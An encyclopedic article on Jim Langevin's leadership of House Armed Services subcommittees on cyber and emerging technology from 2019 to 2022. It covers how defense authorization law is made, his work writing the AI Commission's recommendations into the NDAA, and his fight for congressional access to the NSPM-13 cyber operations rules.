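# Jim Langevin's leadership of the House Armed Services subcommittees on cyber and emerging technology, 2019–2022

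## Langevin, his two subcommittees and how they made law

Jim Langevin, a Democrat, represented Rhode Island's 2nd congressional district in the US House of Representatives from January 2001 to January 2023. In his last four years there, he chaired two subcommittees of the House Armed Services Committee, which writes defense policy and oversees the Department of Defense. He led the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities (IETC) in 2019 and 2020, and the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems (CITI) in 2021 and 2022. In both posts, he was the House's main overseer of the military's cyber forces, research programs and early efforts to adopt artificial intelligence.

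In 1980, when Langevin was a 16-year-old police cadet in Warwick, Rhode Island, an officer tested a new gun without realizing it was loaded, and the bullet severed Langevin's spinal cord (Associated Press, 2022). He went on to serve in the state legislature and as Rhode Island's secretary of state, and became the first quadriplegic to serve in Congress, where he specialized in cybersecurity. According to Brown University's *Jim Langevin*, he co-founded the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus and served on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (Solarium Commission), which Congress chartered to propose a national cyber strategy.

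He also knew the emerging-threats subcommittee well by the time he became its chair. While Republicans controlled the House from 2011 until January 2019, he was the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, and a Republican chaired it. George Mason University's *Jim Langevin* dates his time "at the helm" to 2011, counting those eight years in the minority.

### What a subcommittee chair can do

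A chair exerts most of their influence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending but does not provide the money. Congress enacted an NDAA for 64 consecutive fiscal years through fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). A member who gets a clause into the NDAA and keeps it there can expect it to become law, while the same clause in a separate bill may never reach a vote.

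The chair writes the first draft of part of that law, called the subcommittee's mark. The subcommittee sends the mark to the full committee as its portion of the draft NDAA, with policy provisions and recommended funding levels for the subjects it covers. When the full committee takes up the bill, the chair helps gather agreed changes on those subjects into en bloc amendments, which members adopt as a group in a single vote.

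Subcommittee chairs also routinely hold hearings. Under the committee's rules for 2021 and 2022, published in the Congressional Record as *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services for the 117th Congress* (2021), a subcommittee chair sets meeting dates after consulting the full committee's chair, the other subcommittee chairs and the ranking member. Two members make a quorum for taking testimony. Members each get five minutes to question witnesses, except the chair and ranking member, who are not bound by the limit. A subcommittee can also vote to close a hearing when open testimony would endanger national security, which is important for a panel whose subjects include military cyber operations.

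A chair who wants a document from the Pentagon or the White House can ask for it in a letter or at a hearing. If officials refuse, the chair can seek a subpoena, which requires a majority of the committee or subcommittee to be present for the vote. The chair can instead write a demand for the document into the mark, so that withholding it would break the law.

The limits on the job are just as important:

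- **Money.** The NDAA gives the Pentagon no budget authority. If Langevin's mark recommended an extra $100 million for research and the separate appropriations bill left it out, the researchers got nothing. The Congressional Research Service does call the NDAA a "fairly reliable indicator" of how Congress will later feel about funding particular programs.
- **The full committee.** Its chair decides which subcommittee receives a bill and, with a majority vote, can take the bill away again. The 2021 rules also kept some subjects out of the subcommittees' hands, among them general defense policy, ongoing military operations, and the organization and reform of the Department of Defense. A plan to move an AI office from one Pentagon chief to another could therefore fall to the full committee.
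- **Other committees.** A provision that touches another committee's territory typically needs a letter from that committee's chair giving up the right to review it. Cyber policy runs into this constantly. Langevin counted some 80 committees and subcommittees with a claim to it, in an interview that FCW's *HASC adds cybersecurity subcommittee* (2021) quoted. "We need to streamline that," he said.

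### How a provision becomes law

Suppose the chair wants the Pentagon to report every year how many AI specialists it employs. In a typical year, a clause requiring this would pass through these stages.

1. *Budget and hearings.* The president sends Congress a budget request, usually in early February. The subcommittee questions officials about the parts in its jurisdiction, and the chair uses their answers to make the case for the report.
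2. *Subcommittee mark.* The chair puts the clause in the mark. Members debate and amend the text, then vote to send it to the full committee. The committees usually have their drafts ready by late April or May.
3. *Full committee.* Members consider all the subcommittee marks along with one from the full committee's chair, which covers subjects that no subcommittee owns. Anyone who wants to add money for AI specialists will often have to name something else to cut.
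4. *House floor.* A special rule determines which amendments members may offer. There can be hundreds, many of them adopted en bloc. The House then passes its version of the bill.
5. *Conference.* The Senate has been writing its own bill, perhaps with no such report in it. In conference, the negotiation that settles differences between the House and Senate versions, members drawn mainly from the two Armed Services committees decide whether to keep the clause, rewrite it or drop it. Sometimes the chambers trade proposals without appointing a formal conference committee. Once a conference committee has filed its report, neither chamber can amend it.
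6. *Signature.* Both chambers approve the same text and send it to the president, who can sign or veto it. President Donald Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 NDAA, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021.

A clause can start in the subcommittee mark and be dropped seven months later, or it can enter the bill as an amendment without having been in the mark. This makes it hard to assign credit. Langevin helped negotiate more than two dozen cybersecurity recommendations into the fiscal 2021 NDAA, according to The Hill's *Langevin hopeful new Armed Services panel will shine new spotlight on cybersecurity*. He chaired IETC at the time, but he was also a member of the Solarium Commission, which made the recommendations.

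Langevin also sponsored bills outside the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction. In the same February 2021 interview, he talked about reviving the Cyber Diplomacy Act, which would create a cyber office in the State Department, and about creating a Bureau of Cyber Statistics in the Commerce Department. Chairing a subcommittee gave him no special power over either bill.

### From IETC to CITI

IETC had an unusually mixed portfolio, covering intelligence, special operations and weapons of mass destruction as well as software, networks and laboratories. On February 3, 2021, the committee dissolved it and divided its work between two new subcommittees, raising the total number from six to seven. Langevin chaired CITI, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, chaired the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Special Operations.

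Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who chaired the full committee, announced CITI in a joint statement with Langevin, which the House Armed Services Committee published. They argued that "a more targeted focus" would let the committee achieve more than IETC had. They praised IETC for advancing cyber and AI capabilities, helping the Pentagon attract and keep scientists and engineers, and having "funded defense research", though the subcommittee could only authorize the funding. Smith and Gallego gave a more practical reason in a separate statement, quoted in Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021). The Pentagon is the largest federal agency, and they wanted every subcommittee to have enough time and staff to oversee its share.

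Langevin had wanted a House panel devoted to cybersecurity for some time, but other committees had resisted. CITI gave him one, but only within Armed Services, and it did not change the claims to jurisdiction of the other committees on his list of 80.

The announcement listed eight areas of jurisdiction. Under the formal rules, which the committee adopted the same day, CITI handled only "policy" in some areas, meaning statutes, regulations and directives. In others it also handled "programs and accounts", meaning acquisition programs and the budget lines that pay for them.

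| Area of jurisdiction | CITI's reach under the committee's rules |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Policy, programs and accounts |
| Cyber security, operations and forces | Policy, programs and accounts |
| Information technology and systems | Policy, programs and accounts |
| Science and technology | Policy and programs, with the budget lines for basic research, applied research and some advanced development |
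| Defense-wide research and development | Programs and accounts, except missile defense (the announcement also excluded space) |
| Computer software acquisition | Policy only |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Policy only |
| Electronic warfare | Policy only |

Langevin could recommend a funding level for an AI program in his mark. On electronic warfare, he could propose a policy change, but the Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces had jurisdiction over the jamming equipment on an Air Force fighter.

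Gallego's panel took over special operations forces, counterterrorism, military and national intelligence, counter-proliferation, countering weapons of mass destruction, and other sensitive military operations. Smith and Gallego suggested in their statement that Gallego would also handle disinformation, but the committee's rules assigned information operations to CITI.

The new subcommittee opened during the crisis over the SolarWinds breach. Investigators had discovered in December 2020 that Russian hackers had compromised much of the federal government, including the Pentagon, through SolarWinds, an IT company. Smith and Langevin did not mention the breach in their announcement, but it made the assignment popular. Langevin told The Hill that CITI's roster had filled faster than any other subcommittee's, and that members who were not on it were also asking for briefings. His plans also covered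 AI, research and development, recruiting technical talent for the defense workforce, cloud computing and supply chain security.

### Stefanik, then Banks

For most of this period, Langevin's Republican counterpart was Elise Stefanik of New York. She chaired the emerging-threats subcommittee in 2017 and 2018, before "Intelligence" was added to its name, and Langevin was her ranking member. Democrats won the House in November 2018, and in January 2019 Langevin became chair of IETC and Stefanik its ranking member, according to the committee's list of new subcommittee leaders, which Inside Defense published.

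Langevin and Stefanik were already working together on AI before the switch. At a hearing Stefanik chaired on December 11, 2018, Langevin recalled that he had complained in June of a "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI at the Pentagon. He was pleased that the department had since launched the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office of nearly 30 people meant to spread the use of AI across the military, and he wanted to know how it would work with the services. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), he also credited "Chairwoman Stefanik's leadership" for the law that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (AI Commission) and said he had been proud to join her in the effort. By his account, the commission began as a Republican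 chair's project that he supported from the minority. He later spent two years writing its advice into law.

Stefanik moved with Langevin to CITI in February 2021 and stayed about three months. In May, House Republicans removed Liz Cheney of Wyoming as chair of the House Republican Conference, their third-ranking leadership post, and elected Stefanik in her place. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the full committee's ranking member, then named Jim Banks of Indiana to succeed Stefanik as CITI's ranking member, as Inside Defense reported. Banks had served on IETC and co-chaired the committee's Future of Defense Task Force, which called for retiring older weapons and spending more on emerging technologies. He remained ranking member until Langevin left Congress, so he was Langevin's Republican counterpart for most of 2021 and 2022.

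### Retirement and later work

Langevin announced on January 18, 2022, that he would not run again. Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office issued the *Pelosi Statement on the Retirement of Congressman Jim Langevin* (2022) the same day. He said in a video, covered in Providence Business News' *U.S. Rep. Langevin will not seek reelection*, that it was time "to chart a new course" and spend more time near home with family and friends.

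He explained his decision more fully to the Associated Press that spring. He said the commute to Washington had worn him down physically, and he wanted to try something new while he was still young and healthy enough. The bitterness in Congress after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, had also played a part, though he did not want to "overplay" it. "I'm a policy wonk," he said, and he liked working with both parties. He did not mention that Republicans had a strong chance of winning the House that November, which The Public's Radio noted in *Rep. Jim Langevin won't seek re-election*. They did win, so Langevin would have lost the chairmanship even if he had been re-elected.

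CITI continued after party control of the House changed, but was renamed the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation. Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, who had co-chaired the Solarium Commission, led it from January 2023 until he left Congress in April 2024. Don Bacon of Nebraska succeeded him and was still chair in late 2026, with Ro Khanna of California as ranking member. All three had served on IETC under Langevin.

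Langevin returned to Rhode Island College, his alma mater, as distinguished chair of its Institute for Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies. In early 2024 Governor Dan McKee signed an executive order creating a state AI task force and named Langevin its chair, according to NewsRadio RI's *State Task Force To Deal With Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The task force first met that July. In December it split into six teams to study government, education, health care, finance, small business, and manufacturing and defense.

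The task force released its action plan on January 28, 2026. Its members want more AI training and apprenticeships, trials of AI in government services, a central body to give guidance, and a hub called AI for Rhode Island where businesses could test trusted tools on their own data. In Rhode Island Current's *Rhode Island releases its roadmap for AI* (2026), task force member Tim Henry, a Rhode Island College professor, said the group was not asking the government for "strict regulations". Langevin called the plan a blueprint and said it should not be "a one-and-done". He has less leverage in this role than he had in Congress, where he could put his own draft to a vote. The plan recommends that the state appoint an owner for each main theme, but does not name any.

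## Writing the AI Commission's advice into defense law

On March 20, 2018, Stefanik introduced a House bill to create a national commission on artificial intelligence that would review advances in the technology, U.S. competitiveness, and the consequences for national security. Congress created the AI Commission that August through the fiscal 2019 NDAA. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman.

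The law required the commissioners to submit an initial report and an annual report. They chose to send Congress recommendations every quarter as well, and had published more than 80 by September 2020. The quarterly schedule allowed Langevin and Stefanik to put the first batch into the annual NDAA they were writing in summer 2020, instead of waiting for the final report in March 2021. The commission's staff worked closely with the subcommittee's, and the final report included draft legislation in an appendix.

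### The two hearings

Langevin called the commissioners before IETC on September 17, 2020, after the House passed its fiscal 2021 bill but before Congress settled the final text. The witnesses were Schmidt, Work, former Federal Communications Commission member Mignon Clyburn, and Dakota State University president José-Marie Griffiths. The House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), records Langevin describing competition between great powers as "also a race for talent". He acknowledged that open academic research is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's need for secrecy, but argued that openness was why Americans could innovate faster than their rivals.

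Langevin asked what Congress had still failed to do. Schmidt, Griffiths and Work all named the workforce first, while Clyburn named money. Work's second choice was a national AI research resource, which would give university researchers and small companies the computing power and data that only large companies could afford.

He also asked which other committees the commissioners were meeting. Schmidt replied that the two Armed Services committees controlled most of the subject. Work's written answer suggested that the advice would be hard to pass through one subcommittee, because six committees had formal oversight of the commission and its members and staff had approached at least 12 more, including those handling appropriations, immigration and the federal civil service.

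Stefanik focused on data, asking how the Pentagon could get past classification and intellectual property rules that kept useful data from AI developers. Work recalled that Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone video, had stalled at first because the footage needed to train the algorithms was classified as secret. He asked about declassifying it and found that doing so was easy and would reveal no secrets. He wanted the JAIC and the Pentagon's chief data officer to have the power to make such decisions themselves.

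The second hearing, on March 12, 2021, was a joint session of CITI and the House Oversight Committee's national security subcommittee, which Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts chaired. Schmidt, Work and Clyburn returned, joined by Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist and the first head of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm backed by the CIA. They had just published a final report of about 750 pages. Langevin counted more than 100 recommendations in it, over 50 of them within the Armed Services Committee's purview (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

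The commissioners wanted the military to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which Work defined as having the foundations in place to use AI throughout the force. Stefanik warned that China would overtake the United States within a decade unless Washington fixed its organizational and investment problems in the next four years, and she wanted the Pentagon to take more risks. Langevin also spoke of rivals investing heavily, but said that building AI ethically and with respect for human rights "sets our Nation apart".

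When Mike Rogers asked whether China was leading the race, Schmidt said the United States was slightly ahead overall. He said China was doing better in electronic commerce, financial transactions and surveillance, and that the American lead could disappear within a few years.

### Eleven, thirteen and eleven more

In September 2020 Langevin counted 11 provisions in the House bill that came from the commission's first-quarter recommendations. Stefanik called them 11 amendments, but members had bundled them into fewer. The full committee took up the subcommittee's agreed changes en bloc on July 1, 2020. According to the House Armed Services Committee's file of amendments, one of Langevin's amendments contained five sections. Stefanik offered a second package.

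At the March 2021 hearing, Langevin said the effort had yielded 13 provisions in the enacted law, most of them on the workforce. He did not list them or explain the increase. The most likely explanation is that negotiators added material from the Senate bill, which also contained some of the commission's recommendations.

In September 2021 the full committee adopted 11 new amendments to the fiscal 2022 NDAA by voice vote, according to a Langevin press release republished by Vote Smart. Langevin offered them with Stefanik, who had by then given up the ranking member's post on CITI. The figure covers only what passed in committee, so it cannot be added to the 13 that became law.

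At least three of Langevin's proposals from that markup survived in some form in the law that President Joe Biden signed in December 2021:

- **A science and technology strategy.** Langevin wanted the Pentagon to write one every four years, with both near-term and long-term goals and attention to ethical use. Congress made the strategy a permanent requirement.
- **A chief digital recruiting officer.** This official would work on attracting and keeping people with digital skills.
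- **Courses for senior leaders.** Langevin proposed a short course on emerging technologies for senior civilians. The enacted version also covered military leaders.

Some amendments adopted in a markup cannot become law because they change only the report that accompanies the bill, but they can still get members answers. One of Langevin's, listed in the House Armed Services Committee file for September 2021, directed the head of the JAIC to brief the committee on GAMECHANGER, a tool that uses AI to search millions of pages of Pentagon policy.

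### Moving the JAIC

The JAIC began under the Pentagon's chief information officer. The commissioners wanted it to report to the secretary of defense, who could delegate oversight to the deputy secretary. They thought the information officer should build the cloud services and data systems while the JAIC concentrated on practical uses of AI. They also expected the military services to move faster if the center reported directly to one of the department's top two officials.

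Langevin put the change in the subcommittee's June 2020 mark, which made the deputy secretary responsible for the JAIC and gave the center a "board of directors" drawn from civilian and military leaders, universities and companies. The subcommittee approved the whole mark in a 25-minute virtual session. Breaking Defense covered the session in *HASC Emerging Threats Bolsters JAIC*. Stefanik said the change showed how urgently the military needed AI in its weapons, health care, maintenance and cybersecurity.

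In July the full committee added Langevin's proposal for a steering committee on emerging technology, whose leaders would coordinate with the JAIC's new board. The House then passed the bill.

At the September hearing, Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, pointed out that the secretary could already move the JAIC without a new law. She asked why this had not happened and why senators should agree to require it. Work answered that the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, was very capable and that the department was happy with the JAIC's progress, but he still thought that the sooner it moved, the better. Schmidt said that some officials had not wanted a JAIC at all two or three years earlier, and that reform in such a large bureaucracy had to be forced from the top.

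The final law kept the provision moving the JAIC under the deputy secretary but made its board of directors a board of advisors. Members would give independent advice on strategy, ethics and the workforce, without the authority that "directors" had implied. Congress also let the JAIC's director award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. MeriTalk incorrectly reported in March 2021 that the center now answered to the secretary and that the board had acquisition authority.

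Langevin's amendment would have established the steering committee, but the enacted version only permitted the secretary of defense to create one. The commission had wanted a seat for the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but Langevin's text named the Pentagon's intelligence chief instead. In March 2021, Work again asked Congress to direct the Pentagon to form the committee, with the intelligence community represented on it.

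The JAIC lasted only about another year as a separate organization. In February 2022 the Pentagon opened the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the JAIC, the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists. The new office reported to the deputy secretary, keeping the reporting line that Langevin had written into law for the JAIC.

That reporting line ended in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Pentagon's main AI office to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, the department's technology chief. This restored a layer of management between the office and the Pentagon's top two officials, though under a different official than before. A reorganization in January 2026 kept this arrangement.

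### Hiring and training

Griffiths led the commission's work on the federal workforce, which included interviews with more than 150 experts. She told Langevin's panel that when organizations failed to adopt AI, it was almost always because they had too few qualified engineers and too few senior leaders who understood it. Organizations often bought the wrong software, or failed to buy any, because their contracting staff knew too little about it.

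The July 2020 amendments turned this diagnosis into instructions for the Pentagon. As the House Armed Services Committee text set them out, they would have required:

- **Training for hiring staff.** Recruiters, hiring managers and human resources staff would learn the basics of software, data science and AI, and which special hiring powers they could use. A fifth of them had to finish in the first year and another tenth each year after that, reaching 80 percent in the seventh year.
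- **Portfolios.** At least one major command in each military department would try judging technical applicants partly on samples of their best work, such as software they had written.
- **Unclassified workspaces.** New employees could begin work while waiting for a security clearance. Interns and visiting experts could use any spare desks.
- **Online courses.** Staff who completed an approved AI course in their own time could earn a reward: a 24-hour pass for service members, or up to eight hours' leave for civilians.
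- **Part-time faculty.** Defense laboratories and research agencies would open at least 10 positions for professors in the first year, with at least five reserved for AI and machine learning. The professors could bring students to help, and earn bonuses for referring others.

Langevin sponsored the first four, and Stefanik sponsored the fifth. The enacted law included versions of the hiring-staff training, portfolio trial, online courses and faculty program.

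Griffiths also supported expanding exchanges between the Pentagon and technology companies, and adding computational thinking to the military's aptitude test. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into steps a computer could carry out. The change would help the military find recruits who had this talent but had never studied computer science. In March 2021, Work argued that many such people were already in uniform and that the services had no way to identify them.

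These measures did not create a career path for technical staff. Clyburn told the second hearing that the most urgent need was permanent military and civilian career fields in software development, data science and AI. Many of the government experts the commissioners had interviewed at the start had since left because they could not keep working on AI. Schmidt described meeting a brilliant young cyberattack analyst who was about to be rotated into a nontechnical job.

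### The Digital Service Academy and the digital reserve

The commission's boldest workforce proposal was a new federal university, the US Digital Service Academy. Students would pay no tuition and study subjects such as AI, software engineering and computational biology, but would then have to work for five years as civil servants. In 2020, Schmidt called it "perhaps, our strongest recommendation" and said there was "infinite appetite" for it, if Congress could find the money.

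Stefanik was enthusiastic about the idea in March 2021 and asked what obstacles it faced. Clyburn listed the cost, the time it would take, and doubts about adding another institution alongside the existing service academies. Work estimated the initial investment at $40 million, but the commission had not calculated the annual running cost.

A more basic problem was that the academy would need up to seven years to graduate its first class, too late to help the military become AI-ready by 2025. Houlahan asked whether expanding existing officer-training scholarships would be cheaper. Rogers, who liked the academy, wanted scholarships at existing universities in the meantime.

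The commissioners proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps for people unwilling to leave their jobs. Its members would work for the government at least 38 days a year, advising agencies, teaching and helping to build software. Houlahan, an engineer and former Air Force reservist, said that nobody had called on her during her years in the reserve. She also asked how the corps would handle conflicts of interest for members employed by defense contractors. Clyburn said there should be vetting but offered no detailed rules.

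Congress created neither institution in the form the commission wanted. Lynch announced at the hearing that he would co-sponsor a bill by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on IETC, to create the academy, but it did not pass. A 2021 bill to create the digital reserve did not pass either. In December 2022, as Langevin was leaving office, Congress authorized the Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy, a scholarship program for students at existing universities, who repay the money with government service. This was much closer to what Houlahan and Rogers had suggested than to a new campus.

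### Langevin's view of military AI

Langevin saw AI mainly as a way to connect existing forces and help people make decisions. In his September 2021 statement, republished by Vote Smart, he predicted that future battles would depend less on any one weapon than on linking systems and analyzing data from hundreds of sensors so that commanders could make better choices. To achieve this, he wanted faster innovation, simpler purchasing rules and a workforce that understood AI, "from the lab experts to generals and admirals".

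In 2020 Langevin asked the commissioners how the United States could protect itself from countries that developed AI without safeguards, and whether any serious international effort was under way. Work pointed to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and to a meeting that week of 100 officials from 13 democracies, hosted by the JAIC, on the ethical use of military AI. Schmidt was more pessimistic, saying that China already had the technology for AI surveillance and that he knew of no technical way to stop its misuse.

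In March 2021, Ro Khanna asked how people would keep making defense decisions. Robert Work cited the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that allow "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. He took this to mean that a human would always make decisions over human life. The directive's wording is looser, leaving officials to decide how much judgment is appropriate and when someone must exercise it. Work also said that no machine should have the authority to order a preemptive nuclear strike, and that Washington should ask its rivals to agree.

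Langevin responded that other countries might "do things very differently" and that American leadership in international talks would be critical. He did not question Work's reading of the directive and proposed no new legal limit on autonomous weapons at either hearing. Stefanik had said in 2020 that ethical principles and an appropriate level of human oversight would be critical to public trust, but she also did not ask about weapons.

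### Criticism of the commission

Several commissioners came from companies that stood to gain from government spending on AI. Andrew Moore, who led the commission's research group, worked at Google, and Schmidt still owned a lot of stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet. The commission's secrecy also caused concern. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the commission in 2019 for access to its records and meetings. The government argued that open-records law did not apply to the commission, but a federal judge ruled in December 2019 that it did, and ordered public meetings in June 2020. The commission then opened meetings of the full commission to the public.

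At the March 2021 hearing, Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican, suggested that Schmidt was comfortable with monopolies and objected to a plan for sharing military radio spectrum that she said would benefit Alphabet and other large technology companies. Schmidt disclosed his shareholding, denied that Alphabet was benefiting from any of the 5G projects, and argued that sharing would let more companies use the airwaves. When Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, asked about concentration in the technology industry, Schmidt said that global competition required large companies and that Congress should regulate any bad behavior. He answered the economic complaint, but not the question of whether executives should advise Congress on a market in which they had a stake.

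Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, had a different objection in 2020. He cited federal research showing that some facial recognition systems were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American and Asian faces, and said the commission's early work had almost nothing on diversity. Schmidt agreed with him about the problem. Griffiths said the answer was better testing and a more representative workforce, and that the commission was looking at schools and routes into AI jobs that did not require a degree.

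Other critics objected to treating AI as a race. In 2020 Schmidt had summed up the commission's approach as "We want America to win", and in 2021 Louie spoke of the "next arms race". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, warned that the final report could encourage the spread of weapons that decide whom to kill. The commissioners had rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody could verify it and that Russia and China would probably not comply. Work also defended the competition as one of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression of minorities.

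These critics criticized Schmidt, the commission or its report, and did not single out Langevin, but he was one of the commission's strongest supporters in Congress. In 2020, soon after Schmidt stopped chairing the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, Langevin told him that he wanted to keep him involved with the board because "we can't lose you". Langevin did not ask about the commissioners' financial interests at either hearing.

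## Access to secret cyber rules and the creation of a National Cyber Director

Langevin and the Pentagon mostly had the same goals for artificial intelligence, but he spent more than a year trying to read the rules the military was following for cyber operations.

President Trump signed those rules, NSPM-13, in August 2018. The classified memorandum governs how officials approve military cyber operations. It replaced Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama issued in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. C4ISRNET reported that Obama's directive required the president's approval for operations outside US networks. Herb Lin adds in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (2022) that the Defense Department, the State Department and other agencies had to reach a consensus.

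Under NSPM-13, the president can delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. The secretary can then settle questions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council, where the White House coordinates security policy. Some decisions still belong to the president, according to a Joint Staff official whom Lin cites, but the public does not know exactly which ones.

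The change mattered because the military was becoming more aggressive. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a strategy called "defend forward", which meant entering foreign networks to disrupt attacks before they reached the United States. That November, Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, sent defensive teams to three European countries. In the fiscal 2019 NDAA, Congress had already recognized cyber operations as traditional military activities and allowed action against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran in response to cyberattacks. But the White House would not show Congress the rules for using these powers.

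### The fight to read NSPM-13

In February 2019 the leaders of the full committee and of IETC wrote to Trump to request the memorandum. According to MeriTalk, the signers were Democrats Adam Smith and Langevin and Republicans Mac Thornberry of Texas and Stefanik. Thornberry, then the full committee's ranking member, said the Obama administration had shared its own rules.

Langevin raised the matter publicly at an IETC hearing on March 13, 2019, warning that withholding the guidance could have "far-reaching consequences" for the NDAA (House Armed Services Committee, *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request for U.S. Cyber Command*, hearing transcript, 2019). He also rebuked Kenneth Rapuano, the Pentagon's principal cyber adviser, for submitting his written testimony more than 40 hours late.

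Stefanik asked Rapuano whether adversaries might see the new strategy as an escalation. He replied that the approval process dealt with that risk in three stages:

1. The president makes a determination for certain types of operations.
2. Agencies with the most at stake help develop the plan.
3. Officials resolve any remaining conflicts, including concerns about unintended escalation.

This gave members an outline of the process, but they still could not check it against the text.

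In July, Langevin offered an amendment to the fiscal 2020 NDAA that would force the White House to hand over all presidential memorandums on the Pentagon's cyber operations. The House adopted it by voice vote as part of a package of amendments. In Roll Call's *House to Trump*, Langevin said he could not recall an administration withholding such a significant document from Congress.

A senior administration official responded that the White House "keeps Congress appropriately informed of cyber operations" through briefings and documents, but did not directly address whether it was withholding NSPM-13. Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee, did not think he needed to see the memorandum. He had received several briefings on it and was "very comfortable" with them. Joe Manchin, the panel's senior Democrat, would say only that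 he had received some briefings.

Members who have the text of the rules can check for themselves who may approve what. In a briefing, they depend on officials to describe the rules fully, although Rounds may have learned everything he needed that way.

That July, Thornberry said the White House counsel had agreed to follow the Obama-era precedent. Congress still used the final fiscal 2020 NDAA, which Trump signed in December 2019, to give the White House 30 days to provide the documents. The law also required the secretary of defense to send the defense committees, by March 1, a written summary of the previous year's named cyber operations.

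The House committee read NSPM-13 for the first time in early 2020, and senators on the Armed Services Committee could also review it. Langevin said he was "now more confident that the necessary checks are in place" but remained "deeply disappointed" that getting the documents had taken more than 17 months. He had won Congress access to the policy but had not changed it, and he did not call for changes after reading it.

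He did want better evidence that the operations were working, with "meaningful metrics for success" beyond the number conducted. General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, later told lawmakers that it had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). Lawmakers cannot judge from that total whether the missions made cyberspace more stable, which was Langevin's concern.

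### What happened to the policy

The Biden administration began reviewing NSPM-13 in early 2022. The main dispute was over operations that pass through a third country. If Russian hackers used a server in France, for example, Cyber Command might want to disable it, and the State Department might want to warn the French government first. Under Trump's rules, the Pentagon could reportedly override the State Department's objections without explaining itself or telling the White House.

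Negotiators agreed that spring to give the State Department more say over these notifications, according to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*, but Biden had not yet signed the agreement. Lin says the planned change would require the Pentagon to keep the State Department and the White House informed of its reasons for going ahead.

Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, supported broader review of the riskiest operations. He argued that, besides speed, officials had to consider whether another country would see an operation as a violation of its sovereignty, whether rivals would copy it, and how much damage it would do.

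Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former top lawyer, replied that requiring the National Security Council to decide each case would defeat the purpose of delegation. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, warned Congress that significant changes could affect its work. Republican Mike Gallagher said the agreement risked undermining national security.

Lin thought both sides had framed the choice badly. He saw little sense in sending every cyber operation to the president, since most have limited effects, but he wanted the president to explicitly approve any that could affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons. He also wanted the administration to publish more about which operations needed the president's approval. The public still could not read the rules, which Langevin had been able to read in 2020.

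After Trump returned to office, his administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 as part of a new cyber strategy, though the plans could still change, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). On August 12, 2026, Trump signed a separate memorandum allowing vetted American companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments are in charge of the program, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

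In *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), the law firm Wiley compared the 2026 program's review process to NSPM-13's. Under the program, the government must approve every operation, and each company must post a $1 million bond. The important difference is that Trump used NSPM-13 to delegate military authority to the defense secretary in 2018, while the 2026 program uses private companies under civilian supervision.

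### From White House coordinator to National Cyber Director

Langevin's other major cyber project, pushing for a stronger White House cyber office, began about a decade before he chaired IETC. He first encountered the idea while co-chairing a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2010 he introduced the Executive Cyberspace Authorities Act, an early version of the law Congress passed ten years later.

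Langevin made the case for a National Cyber Director in a floor speech on December 7, 2020, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Cyber Director Act* (2020). Cybersecurity is not a core mission for most agencies, so they tend to underinvest in it. He argued that only the White House could make them cooperate, ensure they had enough money, and coordinate some two dozen agencies during a serious attack.

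Presidents George W. Bush and Obama had both improved coordination from the White House, and Trump at first kept the cybersecurity coordinator's post. But the post existed at the president's discretion, and in 2018 National Security Adviser John Bolton eliminated it. Langevin called this one of the worst cybersecurity policy decisions ever. He also said it finally got his proposal through by showing colleagues why Congress should make the job permanent.

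By then Congress had created the Solarium Commission through the fiscal 2019 NDAA. Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, and Gallagher co-chaired the 14-member commission, and Pelosi appointed Langevin to it. Its report, published in March 2020, contained 82 recommendations, including the creation of a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director.
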